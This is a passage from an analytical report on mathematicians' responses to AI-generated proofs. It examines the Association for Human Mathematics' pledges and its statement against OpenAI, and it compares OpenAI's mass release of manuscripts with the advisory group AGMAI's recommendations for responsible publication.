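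Translation is the most awkward case. A member who has given a lecture in Portuguese might want to use a model to produce English notes to put online. The ideas and the original sentences are the member's own, but the model would write every English sentence, and the AHM contrasts members' own writing with the "outputs of AI tools". Read strictly, this rules the translation out, though a more lenient reader could reply that the model has generated no mathematics. The strict reading would burden mathematicians who don't write English easily and do little for the AHM's purposes, since the lecturer has already done the thinking. The member may still use a model to read somebody else's paper in translation, because that involves no publishing.

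Joint work raises another difficulty. The promise not to use AI in research is personal, so a caucus member can apparently write a paper with somebody who does use it, provided that person knows about the commitment. But the rule on writing applies to everything a member publishes, including a co-author's pages in a joint paper, so a co-author who drafted a section with a chatbot would have to rewrite it without one.

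The first commitment also has some surprising consequences. A member who wrote to OpenAI about a gap in one of its October manuscripts would be giving the company mathematical knowledge, but the same member could describe the gap on a blog that OpenAI's staff could read. The commitment applies more clearly to advising. The advisory group that OpenAI worked with consists of unpaid academics who tell AI companies what mathematicians would like them to do, which on a literal reading is consultation. On that reading, an AHM member could not serve on it, even though the AHM's October 7 statement, *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), cites the group's advice with approval.

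The first commitment makes more sense as a promise not to cooperate deliberately with the companies than as a ban on using their chatbots. Using a commercial chatbot could count as providing mathematical knowledge if the company trains its models on what people type, which was the fear behind Buckmaster's complaint about Codex. But that reading would forbid most research with AI to every member and leave the optional commitment little to add. Even the narrower promise is hard to apply to a collaboration like Buckmaster's with Alpöge of Anthropic, which Buckmaster considers purely personal.

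### The AHM's reasons

The compulsory rules are stricter about writing than about discovery. A member may let a model find the central idea of a proof but may not let it write the paragraph that explains the idea. On its home page, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) justifies this by saying that mathematical progress needs human expertise, which people develop "through writing and careful thinking". Someone who has to explain a machine's proof in their own words must first work out why each step holds, and may discover that one doesn't. If one model writes the paper and another summarizes it for the reader, nobody has to understand the mathematics. The AHM writes that this "automated production and consumption of mathematics" undermines the intellectual foundations of the field.

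The argument is plausible, and OpenAI's October manuscripts illustrate it well, since hardly anybody understood most of the proofs when they came out. But the rule can also hinder understanding. An AHM member could read a paper like the improved Unique Games one that Fortnow got from Claude, but could not publish it, even if it were clearly labeled as written by a model. That is a considerable loss when experts find a proof nearly unreadable.

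The AHM's second concern is independence. It wants to protect the mathematical community from "the encroachment of corporate interest", and argues that AI companies have chosen mathematics to advertise their products without regard for the effect on the discipline. The Fields medallists had described a similar conflict of aims, but the AHM also concludes that mathematicians have an obligation to act. Its concern about advertising also explains why the first commitment covers publicity as well as labour and advice. If a company uses mathematics mainly as advertising, a famous mathematician's friendly appearance in a video may help it more than a month of technical work.

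The AHM fears that AI tools will take away students' opportunities to gain the deep understanding that mathematicians need. It also writes that journals face an explosion of submissions with AI co-authors. Its home page gives no figures for either claim, and its commitments do fairly little for students directly. They bar members from handing out lecture notes that a model wrote, but don't require a supervisor to keep AI out of a doctoral student's research or a lecturer to keep it out of homework. The working groups on teaching and hiring would have to deal with this. Hiring may matter more, because a student who spends a year learning to prove things unaided will be at a disadvantage if committees simply count papers.

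The AHM's last reason has little to do with mathematics. The AHM says its members strive not to be complicit in the "grave societal, environmental, and economic impacts of the AI industry". In its September announcement, it more bluntly promised to protect mathematicians from the "jaws of AI companies". This objection would still apply if OpenAI had published 722 well-written papers with perfect citations.

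Complicity is also the reason least consistent with the compulsory commitments. A member may pay an AI company for a chatbot every month and use it for research all day. If helping the industry is wrong, giving it money seems wrong too. The most likely explanation is that the AHM compromised to include mathematicians who use AI but distrust the companies. It left complete abstention from AI in research to a caucus, which it describes as a way of standing by colleagues who choose not to use these tools.

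Some members also have more personal motives, according to 凤凰网's *全球千名顶尖数学家联手抵制人工智能* (2026), a Chinese article that relies on unnamed foreign media. They see mathematics as a craft that takes long practice, and they do it partly for the satisfaction of finishing something difficult. They don't want to stop thinking and leave the work to a machine, and they would refuse to publish a result they couldn't fully understand and confirm themselves. This refusal is stricter than the compulsory commitments, which allow a member to publish a theorem that only Lean has checked, as long as the member wrote the paper.

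### How many have joined, and what they have not promised

In early October the AHM listed 808 members, 532 of them (66%) in the AI-free caucus. By October 21 it had 1,008 members, 654 of them (65%) in the caucus, according to Actu Alt Plus, the only source for what seems to be the latest count. The AHM updates its list about once a week, so either figure may have been a few days out of date.

The October release does not seem to have set off a rush to join. The AHM gained its first 808 members in about three or four weeks, at roughly 30 or 40 a day, and the next 200 at perhaps 10 to 20 a day. A slowdown is unsurprising for a new organization, since the people who feel most strongly tend to join at once. The AHM also has far fewer members than the Fields medallists' declaration has signatories. Agreeing with a declaration is easier than giving up consulting work or changing how one writes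 papers, so the gap is a poor measure of how many mathematicians sympathize with the AHM.

Once membership passed a thousand, some news reports exaggerated the pledge. The Chinese article states that more than a thousand mathematicians have promised not to use AI models in their research. *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*, on the French technology site Developpez.com, makes the same claim in its headline. Only 654 members had made that promise by October 21. The other 354 had only agreed not to work with the companies and not to publish AI-generated texts. Both articles also get the association's name wrong, calling it an association of "human mathematicians".

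凤凰网 adds in its headline that the mathematicians will not let AI companies scrape their knowledge (collect it automatically from the internet). None of the three commitments includes this promise, which would be difficult to keep because a mathematician who puts a paper online for colleagues cannot easily stop a company from copying it. The headline also calls the members "top mathematicians", although according to the article they include doctoral students.

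The AHM's September 12 announcement included all three commitments, more than three weeks before OpenAI's mass publication, so the French article is wrong to present the protest as a consequence of that release. The pledge commits only members but applies to every commercial AI company, whereas the AHM's October 7 appeal asked all mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The AHM does not appear to have added any pledges in October or November.

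## What the October 7 statement says and how its claims hold up

The AHM replied to OpenAI within about a day, in a statement of about 200 words that AHM's *Statements* (2026) gives in full. The AHM begins by mentioning that OpenAI is defending lawsuits, and describes the manuscripts as "purporting" to solve well-known problems. It then argues that mathematicians did not ask for the work, that OpenAI ignored the advisory group it relies on for legitimacy, and that this shows "total disregard" for the norms of research. It denies that the release advances mathematics, calls it "a demonstration of power" and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company.

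Readers can check some of the statement's claims against documents, including what the advisory group asked for and what OpenAI claimed about its results. Whether the release displayed power or scholarship is a matter of judgment. Someone could accept every factual claim and still decline the appeal to stop working with OpenAI.

### Who signed it and who republished it

The AHM's Communications Working Group signed the statement, without naming any individuals. The association calls itself collectively run, but its public pages on its aims, membership and statements don't mention a vote on the text or any dissenting members. There was little time for a vote, because the finished statement was already on a second website about 26 hours after OpenAI opened its repository. The AHM had roughly 800 members then, so it seems unlikely that it consulted them all.

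The statement is therefore best read as the working group's position, published in the association's name. Members had signed up to two or three commitments about their own conduct, and could keep all of them while disagreeing with what the working group wrote about OpenAI. The group writes about "mathematicians" in general, as if the whole profession shared its view. Aaronson objected that AHM members speak for themselves and not for the mathematical community. The association is more careful on its home page, where it claims only to represent mathematicians "who share these values".

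The second website was Terence Tao's blog, which probably brought the statement many more readers. In a note above the text, Tao says it is a guest post by the Association for Human Mathematics, taken from its statements page and "converted using AI" from another file format. The conversion changed a few dashes and line breaks but none of the words, so it doesn't conflict with the AHM's rule against publishing AI-generated text.

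The repost is not evidence that Tao agrees with the AHM. On September 21 he had put a nearly identical note above AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guest post by the group that was advising OpenAI. His note on the AHM's text contains no opinion, whereas when he published the Fields medallists' declaration, he wrote that he was proud to be one of the first to sign it. On October 7 Gary Marcus (2026) reproduced comments by Tao in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, but they were about OpenAI's release, not the AHM's statement.

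The statement also reached the business press in Japan. ビジネス+IT's *「OpenAIとの協力を停止せよ」人間中心とAI共存で数学界対立* (2026) quotes the call to stop cooperating with OpenAI in its headline. Its summary covers that call, the remark about power and the importance of human understanding, but omits the lawsuits and the advisory group.

### The lawsuits and the word "purporting"

According to the AHM, OpenAI was defending itself in court against accusations of "illegal plagiarism, copyright infringement, and trademark dilution". The AHM doesn't identify the cases, the courts or the plaintiffs, so readers cannot tell from the statement what OpenAI is accused of copying, how far the cases have got, or whether a court has upheld any of the accusations.

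The three accusations differ in how much they bear on mathematics. Trademark dilution means weakening a famous brand, for example by attaching its name to poor products, and has nothing to do with whether a proof is correct or properly credited. Copyright is more relevant. If a company trained a model on mathematicians' papers without permission, a court might have to decide whether that was lawful, and the Leiden Declaration had already urged mathematical societies to oppose such training. But copyright generally protects the wording of a paper, not the theorem or method in it, so a model could reproduce the central idea of someone's proof in new words without infringing copyright.

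Mathematicians would still call that plagiarism if the author gave no credit. "Illegal plagiarism" is an odd phrase, since plagiarism is mainly an academic offence, but plagiarism is the accusation that matters most here. On the most charitable reading, the AHM is arguing in its opening that a company accused of using other people's writing without permission deserves little trust when it publishes hundreds of papers built on other people's mathematics.

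Some evidence for this comes from within mathematics, and citing it would have served the AHM better than citing unnamed lawsuits. Scientific American reports that the key step in an earlier result by OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019, and that OpenAI's first press release seemed to ignore the earlier work or be unaware of it. Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, nevertheless called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary". OpenAI had also left Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa out of its Navier–Stokes announcement. These failures to give credit don't show that OpenAI broke any law.

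"Purporting" was a reasonable word for many of the manuscripts, since hardly anybody had had time to read them by October 7 and OpenAI had warned that some of the unformalized results could have problems. But the word unfairly casts doubt on the results that Lean had already checked, including the theorem on the Riemann hypothesis. The AHM also understates the size of the release by mentioning only "a number of" high-profile problems. Leech and colleagues report apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank highest in all of mathematics, and they consider at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal.

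### What the advisory group had asked for

The AHM's main argument concerns the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), the nine unpaid academics whom OpenAI had consulted about the release. The AHM writes that OpenAI "has claimed to derive its legitimacy" from them. In its October 6 post, OpenAI made the weaker claim that it had been consulting the group and had "drawn on" its advice to decide how to release the results. It didn't say that the group had approved the release, and the word "legitimacy" is the AHM's.

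According to AGMAI's website, OpenAI first approached some of the group's members about setting up an external advisory board, but they chose, with OpenAI's agreement, to form an independent group instead. The group has no power over any company's decisions and leaves responsibility for them with the company. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that OpenAI had contacted only some of the nine members, that nobody outside the group takes part in its conversations, and that the members have signed nothing that limits what they can say publicly, apart from the obvious duty of confidentiality.

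Even so, the AHM had reason to worry about how OpenAI used the group's name. OpenAI mentioned the group near the top of its post and again in its announcement on X, which had 15.2 million views by the next day. Readers could easily take this as approval. Aaronson, a well-informed reader, came close to doing so on October 7, when he described the results as released "on the recommendation of" OpenAI's advisory group. The group had recommended releasing such results, but it doesn't belong to any company, and it had also asked OpenAI not to produce them in this way.

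The AHM emphasizes that request and reports it accurately. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), dated September 29, notes in its first paragraph that some AI companies are testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use. The group writes that it does not endorse this and asks the companies to stop. The AHM calls these models "internal", which keeps the meaning because the group's complaint was about access.

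The AHM omits the next part, where the group lists three principles behind its recommendations. The first is that a company with significant mathematical results should responsibly release them "as soon as possible". The second is that the company must support the work of understanding the results, including with money, and the third is that mathematicians, not companies, should direct that work. The group also anticipated a release like the one on October 6. It asked companies that publish many results at once to include a document explaining how they chose the problems and how many comparable ones their models had failed to solve.

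The group's advice is consistent. One can want a company to stop producing such results and still want the existing ones published, because a secret proof helps nobody. The group took the same position later in October on another result that OpenAI was holding back. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes the group's argument that the Lean formalization was now complete, so there was "no scientific reason" for further delay.

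OpenAI went against the group's advice by running thousands of advanced problems on an internal model, and it announced in the October 6 post that it would continue. It followed the group's first principle by publishing quickly, but fell short of some of the group's standards for how to publish. Somebody who knows the group's position only from the AHM's statement would probably miss this distinction and conclude that the release itself went against the group's advice.

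The AHM also says the request to stop testing is the "central premise" of the group's position, but the document makes this hard to accept. The group writes that it made its recommendations with the companies' existing practice in mind, so most of the document is about what companies should do with results they already have. The request comes first in the document and the group clearly meant it, but the recommendations don't depend on it.

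The group asked OpenAI to stop testing on September 29, a week before the release, which may have been too late for OpenAI to comply. Much of the work must have existed by then, because OpenAI had reported more than 100 solved problems on September 21. But at least one of the manuscripts Aaronson links to, on building quantum operations with the help of an idealized subroutine, is dated October 5. If the model found that result after September 29, OpenAI continued testing despite the request, but the date may only be when somebody finished the write-up.

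The AHM's complaint that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done" drew a lot of mockery, because mathematicians publish open problems for anyone to solve. The complaint makes more sense given that the mathematicians OpenAI had consulted publicly asked it not to do this kind of work, and that OpenAI never named any outside mathematicians who had wanted it. But it is much too broad as a claim about the whole profession, since OpenAI employs mathematicians who were presumably in favour.

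There is also no good survey on the question. AGMAI received more than 600 replies when it asked mathematicians for their views, but it had asked how a company should release results that already existed. The group describes its recommendations as having the support of "a clear plurality", meaning more support than any alternative but not necessarily a majority. The replies are weak evidence of how many mathematicians wanted OpenAI to attempt the problems in the first place.

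### Did OpenAI claim to have advanced mathematics?

The AHM rejects "OpenAI's assertion that this release advances our subject". Those words do not appear in OpenAI's October 6 post. In the closest sentence, OpenAI hopes that its progress will "push the frontier of human knowledge" and make further progress in mathematics possible, which does not amount to claiming that this has already happened.

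The AHM's paraphrase is still fair, because OpenAI made stronger claims elsewhere. It titled the post *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and ended it by promising to improve its standards for "future disclosures of major scientific advancements", which implies that it considered this release one. According to Slashdot, OpenAI also claimed that all 372 results either resolve open problems or make substantial progress on them. On September 21 OpenAI had written that new mathematical discoveries could have a wide range of applications.

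The two sides mean different things by an advance. If settling an open question counts as an advance, the release was an enormous one, since hundreds of questions that were open in August had answers in October. The AHM refers instead to mathematicians' "particular vision of progress", informed by history and the needs of the field, but in October it didn't explain the vision.

The AHM (2026) gave a fuller account on November 20, after a mathematician at Anthropic announced a Lean proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. It argued that the hypothesis is valuable because it has guided the development of large areas of mathematics. People trying to prove it invented theories that turned out to be useful for other things. The AHM thought the new proof built on more than a century of this work but failed to advance understanding "in the same way". On this view, a proof that nobody can follow adds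 a fact that people can rely on but otherwise leaves mathematics much as it was.

This position is serious, and it explains the sentence in the October statement better than the statement itself does, but not all mathematicians share it. Gowers, a member of the advisory group, had objected to a similar view when he declined to sign the Fields medallists' declaration. By "we reject", the AHM is therefore rejecting one idea of progress in favour of another, and no document could show that to be false.

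### Norms, scholarship and power

The AHM's harshest accusation is that OpenAI showed "total disregard for the norms of scientific research". The advisory group AGMAI's own account of those norms gives the accusation considerable support. According to AGMAI, one of the most important norms in mathematics is that a paper's authors understand its argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Mathematicians who publish major papers also give talks and answer colleagues' questions. For most of the October manuscripts, no human could do any of this on the day of release.

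Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, made a different complaint the same day. He wrote that OpenAI's report would never pass peer review because the company had not revealed how it built and trained the model or exactly what procedure produced the proofs. He was writing in a hurry before a flight, and he went too far when he added that "we know nothing about the failure rate". OpenAI had disclosed how many problems it tried, which gives at least a rough idea of the rate.

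This disclosure is also one reason "total" is wrong. OpenAI also published many Lean proofs, some of its prompts and a record of its corrections. A company with no regard for scientific norms would not have bothered with most of this. It would be more accurate to say that OpenAI followed the norms that were easy to follow and broke the most important one, that somebody should understand a paper before publishing it.

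The AHM also overrates the norms when it writes that they "guarantee" that mathematics remains trustworthy, ethically researched and in the public interest. Peer review and personal responsibility make mistakes rarer and easier to correct, but they don't guarantee any of this, and they have little influence on whether research serves the public.

In the most widely shared sentence of its statement, the AHM calls the size of the release a demonstration of power and not of scholarship. Its figure of "over 700 files" is correct, as OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. But publishing them all on one evening doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted to intimidate anybody, and the advisory group had asked for publication as soon as possible.

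The remark describes OpenAI's position more convincingly than its motives. OpenAI alone could run the model. It chose which problems to attempt, decided when the people working on them would find out, and left others to make sense of the proofs. The AHM expanded on the idea in its November statement, which called programs that investigate deep mathematical questions "instruments of power in scientific research". It warned that scientific power makes other kinds of power possible, including kinds that can threaten human lives, and called for democratic oversight of AI companies. Few readers could have inferred these concerns from the single sentence in October.

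### The request to stop working with OpenAI

The AHM asks mathematicians and the public to view "the value of this publication model" with skepticism, a modest request that even many admirers of the results could accept. It also urges mathematicians to "discontinue their work with OpenAI" and return to a science centred on human understanding.

The second request is vague about what counts as work. It surely covers employment and paid consulting, and probably also meetings like the one in early August, when leading mathematicians gathered at OpenAI's San Francisco offices to discuss what would be left for human experts if AI overtook them. Those who attended were not necessarily enthusiastic about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which carried a Washington Post story on the meeting, quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt on the chance that human expertise in mathematics could be "totally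 lost". It is less clear whether the AHM also wanted mathematicians to stop using ChatGPT in their own research, a use that its compulsory commitments allow.

Advice to OpenAI is the hardest case. If the nine members of the advisory group had taken the request literally, they would have had to quit, and OpenAI would have lost the outside critics whose words the AHM had just used against the company. The AHM may think this would be worthwhile, because being able to mention distinguished advisers makes a company look more respectable whether or not it follows their advice. Its remark about legitimacy suggests this argument, but the AHM never states it. The statement's other complaints are reasons to think badly of OpenAI, but they don't explain how the advisers' leaving would make the company behave better.

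Unlike the membership pledge, the request applies only to OpenAI. When the Riemann proof came from Anthropic in November, the AHM urged mathematicians to free their research from dependence on AI models and the companies that own them, but did not ask them to leave Anthropic. The AHM also set no time limit on the October request and did not say what OpenAI could change to make working with it acceptable again.

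## What the independent advisory group asked for, and how far OpenAI complied

The AHM took its main argument against OpenAI from the opening lines of the recommendations by the advisory group, AGMAI, but the group did not call for a boycott. It asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and it also wrote detailed advice for companies that continue. That advice can be compared point by point with what OpenAI released a week later.

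### Nine academics and an approach from OpenAI

Hairer, one of AGMAI's nine members, writes that OpenAI sought advisers in response to the Fields medallists' declaration. The mathematicians it approached formed AGMAI as an independent group and invited the other members to join. AGMAI announced itself on September 21, ten days after the medallists published their declaration on September 11.

The group's nine members are François Charles of the École normale supérieure in Paris, Camillo De Lellis and the physicist Edward Witten of the Institute for Advanced Study, Timothy Gowers of Cambridge and the Collège de France, Martin Hairer of EPFL in Lausanne and Imperial College London, Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley, Ulrike Tillmann of Oxford, Ravi Vakil of Stanford, and Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard. Gowers, Hairer and Witten have won the Fields Medal. All nine are senior academics, and the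 group includes no doctoral students, who could lose a thesis problem overnight to a release like OpenAI's.

The group offers advice to any AI company whose models are likely to significantly affect mathematics. But its first task came from OpenAI, which had a large number of results from its internal model and wanted to know how to release them. This made people suspicious, and Hairer replied within a day to what he called "a torrent of misinformation". Besides giving the assurances about pay and free speech already described, he said that the Institute for Advanced Study provides the group's legal, technical and communications support, and that members may seek advice from anyone they like.

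These arrangements rule out the crudest kinds of influence, such as a salary or a veto over what the group publishes, but not subtler ones. Gowers, for example, had disclosed that OpenAI gave him free early access to some of its models. A company that decides whom to approach first also has some influence over who ends up in the group, even if it doesn't pick all nine members.

Hairer joined the group, although he conceded that nine people cannot be a representative sample of mathematicians, that companies can ignore advice, and that it would be "very naïve" to expect them not to spin whatever the group said. AI companies had been publishing major results on their own websites with "abject levels of scholarship", and he asked how mathematicians could complain about this if they refused to explain how to do better, even to somebody who might not be asking in good faith. He also thought a refusal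 would let OpenAI portray mathematicians as out-of-touch luddites. He had signed the medallists' declaration, which asks the companies to address the problem urgently, so he would have felt hypocritical turning down the first chance to talk to one of them.

Jerome Buzzi, who commented under Hairer's post, doubted that advising the companies was useful. He wrote that they could easily have hired academics to help them meet scholarly standards if they had been "interested in the slightest", and that mathematicians might do better to organize themselves. His doubt is reasonable, since OpenAI employs mathematicians who would already know that a paper should cite its sources. But advice from employees usually stays inside a company, whereas AGMAI publishes its recommendations, so outsiders can see what it asked of OpenAI and judge the response.

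The group began its recommendations by asking OpenAI, its first client, to stop what it was doing, which is good evidence that the group is not a mouthpiece for the company. But Hairer's fears about influence and publicity were justified, because OpenAI ignored the request and still mentioned the group when it announced the release. Hairer argued that refusing to advise OpenAI might have given the company a publicity victory, but OpenAI could also use the group's agreement for publicity.

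### What 600 replies can show

On September 21 AGMAI put a form on its website and asked mathematicians for their thoughts "as soon as possible". It asked about responsible release in one specific situation, where OpenAI had announced that many results existed but had given no details. Eight days later AGMAI had received more than 600 replies and finished its recommendations.

AGMAI writes that "a clear plurality of respondents" supported its recommendations, but gives no percentages with the claim. A plurality is the largest group and can be less than half, so most respondents may have preferred something else. AGMAI had promised to keep individual replies private, but it could have published totals without breaking that promise.

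The way the group collected the replies is a bigger problem. Mathematicians chose whether to answer, and had about a week to do so. People who considered the exercise illegitimate may not have replied, and neither may people who were happy with OpenAI. Respondents also could not know what OpenAI had found. The company was then reporting more than 100 solved problems, but the October release covered 372 result families. Someone who favoured quick publication of a hundred results might have wanted a slower schedule for 722 papers.

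Still, the survey gives the recommendations more weight than the opinion of nine people would have, because hundreds of mathematicians replied and no rival plan had as much support among them.

### The September 29 recommendations

AGMAI sets different rules depending on whether a person understands the paper. If a mathematician fully understands a proof and takes responsibility for it, the usual academic rules apply, even if a machine found the proof. The mathematician posts a preprint (a public version that no journal has yet reviewed), submits the paper to a journal and gives talks about it.

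AGMAI's rules for the initial release don't require a paper to be submitted to a journal if nobody understands it yet. Some mathematicians would be stricter. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton, who works on several of the problems OpenAI announced, complained that the company named no authors and sent nothing to journals. AGMAI's rule seems more realistic, because journals would struggle to find referees for hundreds of papers at once and no author could answer the referees' questions.

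The distinction has a weakness because the company decides which papers its staff understand. An employee who has nearly mastered a proof can either spend another month on it, then submit it to a journal and take responsibility for any mistakes, or release it at once as a paper that nobody understands. AGMAI asks companies to publish as soon as possible, which favours immediate release.

For papers that nobody understands, the company should first search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently. Mathematicians expect the same of each other when they learn that an idea they rediscovered appeared in an earlier paper. The company should also have a model rewrite each proof in the style of a normal paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements, and without the "wordy reasoning and non-standard terminology"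 that makes many machine-written proofs hard to read. AGMAI recognizes that models may not reach human standards at either task, and wants companies to do the best they can and then support the mathematicians who do the rest.

AGMAI says the papers should go into a scholarly repository that no AI company controls. Each paper needs a permanent identifier, so that a citation still leads to the right text in twenty years, and the repository should record every later change. AGMAI would also like readers to be able to comment on the papers. It strongly recommends that companies not use mathematical results as "marketing vehicles", because doing so has substantial negative externalities, meaning that it burdens people who had no say in the decision. In this case, mathematicians have to read and explain the papers.

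For each result, AGMAI wants the company to disclose the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also encourages companies to publish the model's original output. The prompts matter because somebody who suggests a method to the model has done some of the thinking. Other researchers can use the time and cost to judge whether they have the resources to try something similar.

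The company should formalize proofs as far as possible. If that would take too long, it can publish first but should state clearly how much a computer has checked. For example, a new proof may use an old, accepted theorem that nobody has yet written out in Lean. The computer can then confirm only that the new result follows if the old theorem is true, and readers need to know this.

AGMAI also asks for some standard files that help outsiders check a formalization. One is an index called formalization.yaml, which OpenAI had included with its ten results in August. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains its use. The file listed twelve main results, with each theorem's name and location in the Lean code and the axioms it relies on. Anyone checking that the Lean statements matched the mathematical claims had twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. Another file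 sets up a "challenge" for Comparator, a separate program that re-checks the proofs, so readers don't have to rely on the company's own check.

A company should also explain how it came to use AI on each problem. With any mass release, it should list all the results, explain its choice of problems and count the failures on problems "of comparable difficulty". Difficulty matters here because a success rate across all problems can be misleading. Suppose a model tries 500 famous problems and 3,500 obscure ones, and solves 10 of the famous ones and 360 of the obscure ones. Its overall success rate is about 9%, but its rate on famous problems is only 2%.

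AGMAI wants companies to help pay for the work of understanding their results, and to pay more when the results are important or complex. It wants existing nonprofit institutions with established procedures to choose what to fund, and refuses to take on that role itself. If a company chose, it could pay for conferences on its most impressive theorems and neglect the ones where its model had relied heavily on other people's ideas. Giving up any say over the money also protects AGMAI's members from the accusation that they are steering it to their friends.

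The recommendations end with comments on access to powerful models. In a summary posted on Mastodon the next day, Matteo Capucci, who approved of the document, wrote that the group told companies they would help mathematics more if they gave all mathematicians equitable access to their most advanced models (Capucci, 2026). This fits the group's opening request, in which it objected to testing on models that other scientists cannot use. If OpenAI released the model, that objection would largely disappear.

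Access to the newest model and to computing was unequal in October. Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist in China, told Proofs and Prompts that he had often used ChatGPT to try to settle a well-known question about Thompson's group F. On October 7 he found the answer on OpenAI's list, and guessed that he had lacked the newest model or enough computing. A commercial release would give mathematicians like Wu the model, but perhaps not the computing. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result costs $100 to $1,000. Many mathematicians could not pay for even one failed attempt at that price, though a rich department could afford dozens.

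### How the October release compares

The table shows how far OpenAI had complied when it published the manuscripts on October 6.

| What AGMAI asked for | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Not met | OpenAI said it would continue |
| Publish significant results as soon as possible | Met | OpenAI published 15 days after it first reported having many results |
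| Send papers that a human understands to journals and give talks | Unknown | It is unclear whether anybody at OpenAI fully understood any of the manuscripts |
| Find and cite the sources of ideas | Partly met | Manuscripts have citations, but Moshkovitz found many irrelevant ones in the Unique Games paper |
| Write readable papers | Partly met | Wilton thought the quality varied wildly, and OpenAI promised to improve it |
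| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Not met | OpenAI used its own GitHub repository |
| Provide permanent identifiers and record changes | Partly met | OpenAI keeps a public history of changes, but it also controls the repository |
| Avoid using results as marketing | Unknown | The tone of the post is restrained, but OpenAI plans to release the model |
| Name the model | Partly met | OpenAI identified it only as the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof |
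| Publish prompts and summaries of reasoning for each result | Partly met | OpenAI did so for ten results |
| Give the time and cost of each result | Partly met | OpenAI gave an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state their status | Partly met | OpenAI had formalized the main results of 300 of 719 manuscripts and warned about the rest |
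| Include the standard files for checking Lean proofs | Unknown | OpenAI included them in August, but it is unclear whether it did so for all the October proofs |
| Explain how AI came to be used on each problem | Partly met | OpenAI described its usual procedure |
| List all results and count comparable failures | Partly met | OpenAI published a catalogue and said it had tried about 4,000 problems |
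| Explain how the problems were chosen | Unknown | Wilton says OpenAI did not, but he also overlooked its figure for attempted problems |
| Fund human understanding and let nonprofits distribute the money | Partly met | OpenAI promised to fund events but did not say who would choose them |
| Give mathematicians equitable access to the model | Not met | OpenAI said it was working on a release but gave no date |

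The requests marked "partly met" were met to very different degrees. OpenAI had formalized the main results of about 42% of the manuscripts, but it published prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten of the 372 result families, or less than 3%. The main failing is the small number of summaries rather than their compression, since AGMAI had asked only for summaries.

That failing is hard to excuse. Formalizing a difficult proof takes real work, but OpenAI presumably already had the prompts. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent. If so, the prompts can't have been long or numerous. A model could have summarized the reasoning for the other results. OpenAI may have worried that rivals would learn too much about its methods, but it has not given this as a reason.

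The average of three hours doesn't replace figures for each result either. If 350 of the 372 results had taken one hour each, the other 22 could have taken about 35 hours each and the average would still be three. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, reports that in August OpenAI also gave only a total for its ten results, but gave it in dollars. In October readers had to convert hours of a subscription product into dollars themselves.

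Wilton was too harsh when he wrote that OpenAI had shared no fundamental information about its failure rate, because OpenAI had published the number of attempted problems. But that number doesn't show how many of the unsolved problems were as hard as the solved ones, which is what AGMAI had asked about.

The evidence on citations is mixed. Roman Sauer recognized an unusual technique of his own, and two papers that had used it, one of them his, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and did not complain about a lack of credit. Moshkovitz had a much worse experience with the Unique Games manuscript. Neither example shows how good the citations are in a typical paper. Finding out would take specialists in dozens of fields, which is why AGMAI wanted OpenAI to search thoroughly before publishing anything.

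OpenAI can cite lack of time as a reason for some of this. It had only a week after AGMAI published its recommendations, and the group asked for both a careful literature search and quick publication without saying which mattered more. Finding citations for 722 papers in dozens of fields is a lot of work, even with a model's help. But OpenAI had been consulting the group before September 29. It also chose the release date, and waiting two more weeks would have been a short delay for problems that had been open for decades.

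The repository request is more complicated, because OpenAI was still looking for a community-run host and an ideal one may not have existed. In late October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss the future of research, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) still lists building "connected, curated mathematical repositories" as a task for the community. But OpenAI could have put copies in a general archive such as Zenodo, which is run from CERN, the European physics laboratory, and gives every upload a permanent identifier. Zenodo would have lacked some of the features AGMAI wanted, but OpenAI would no longer have controlled the only official copy.

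OpenAI was most reluctant to comply where doing so would have meant giving up control. It kept the papers in its own repository and the model private, and it promised to fund workshops on "major results" without saying who would decide which results are major. It went furthest on formalization, which made the results more convincing and left every decision with the company. OpenAI may still be sincere about the other requests, since handing over control takes longer than running software, but it gave no dates for its promises, which makes them harder to trust.

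### Changes after the release

OpenAI began correcting the manuscripts almost at once. By October 8 it had withdrawn the three papers because of a sign error, Signal Desk reports. Readers could see the corrections in the public history file, so in this respect the release worked much as AGMAI had intended. The further Lean proofs OpenAI has promised could improve its record on formalization, but the prompts would still be missing.

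Later in October AGMAI pressed the company again, over the formalized result that it was still holding back.

The Harvard summit reached a position close to AGMAI's on working with companies. Harvard CMSA recommends lasting partnerships between universities, industry and government, guided by the mathematical community, with special attention to students and other trainees. It also recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, with experts in each subject guiding the work. But its top recommendations don't repeat AGMAI's request that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use.

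## How the public and other mathematicians reacted

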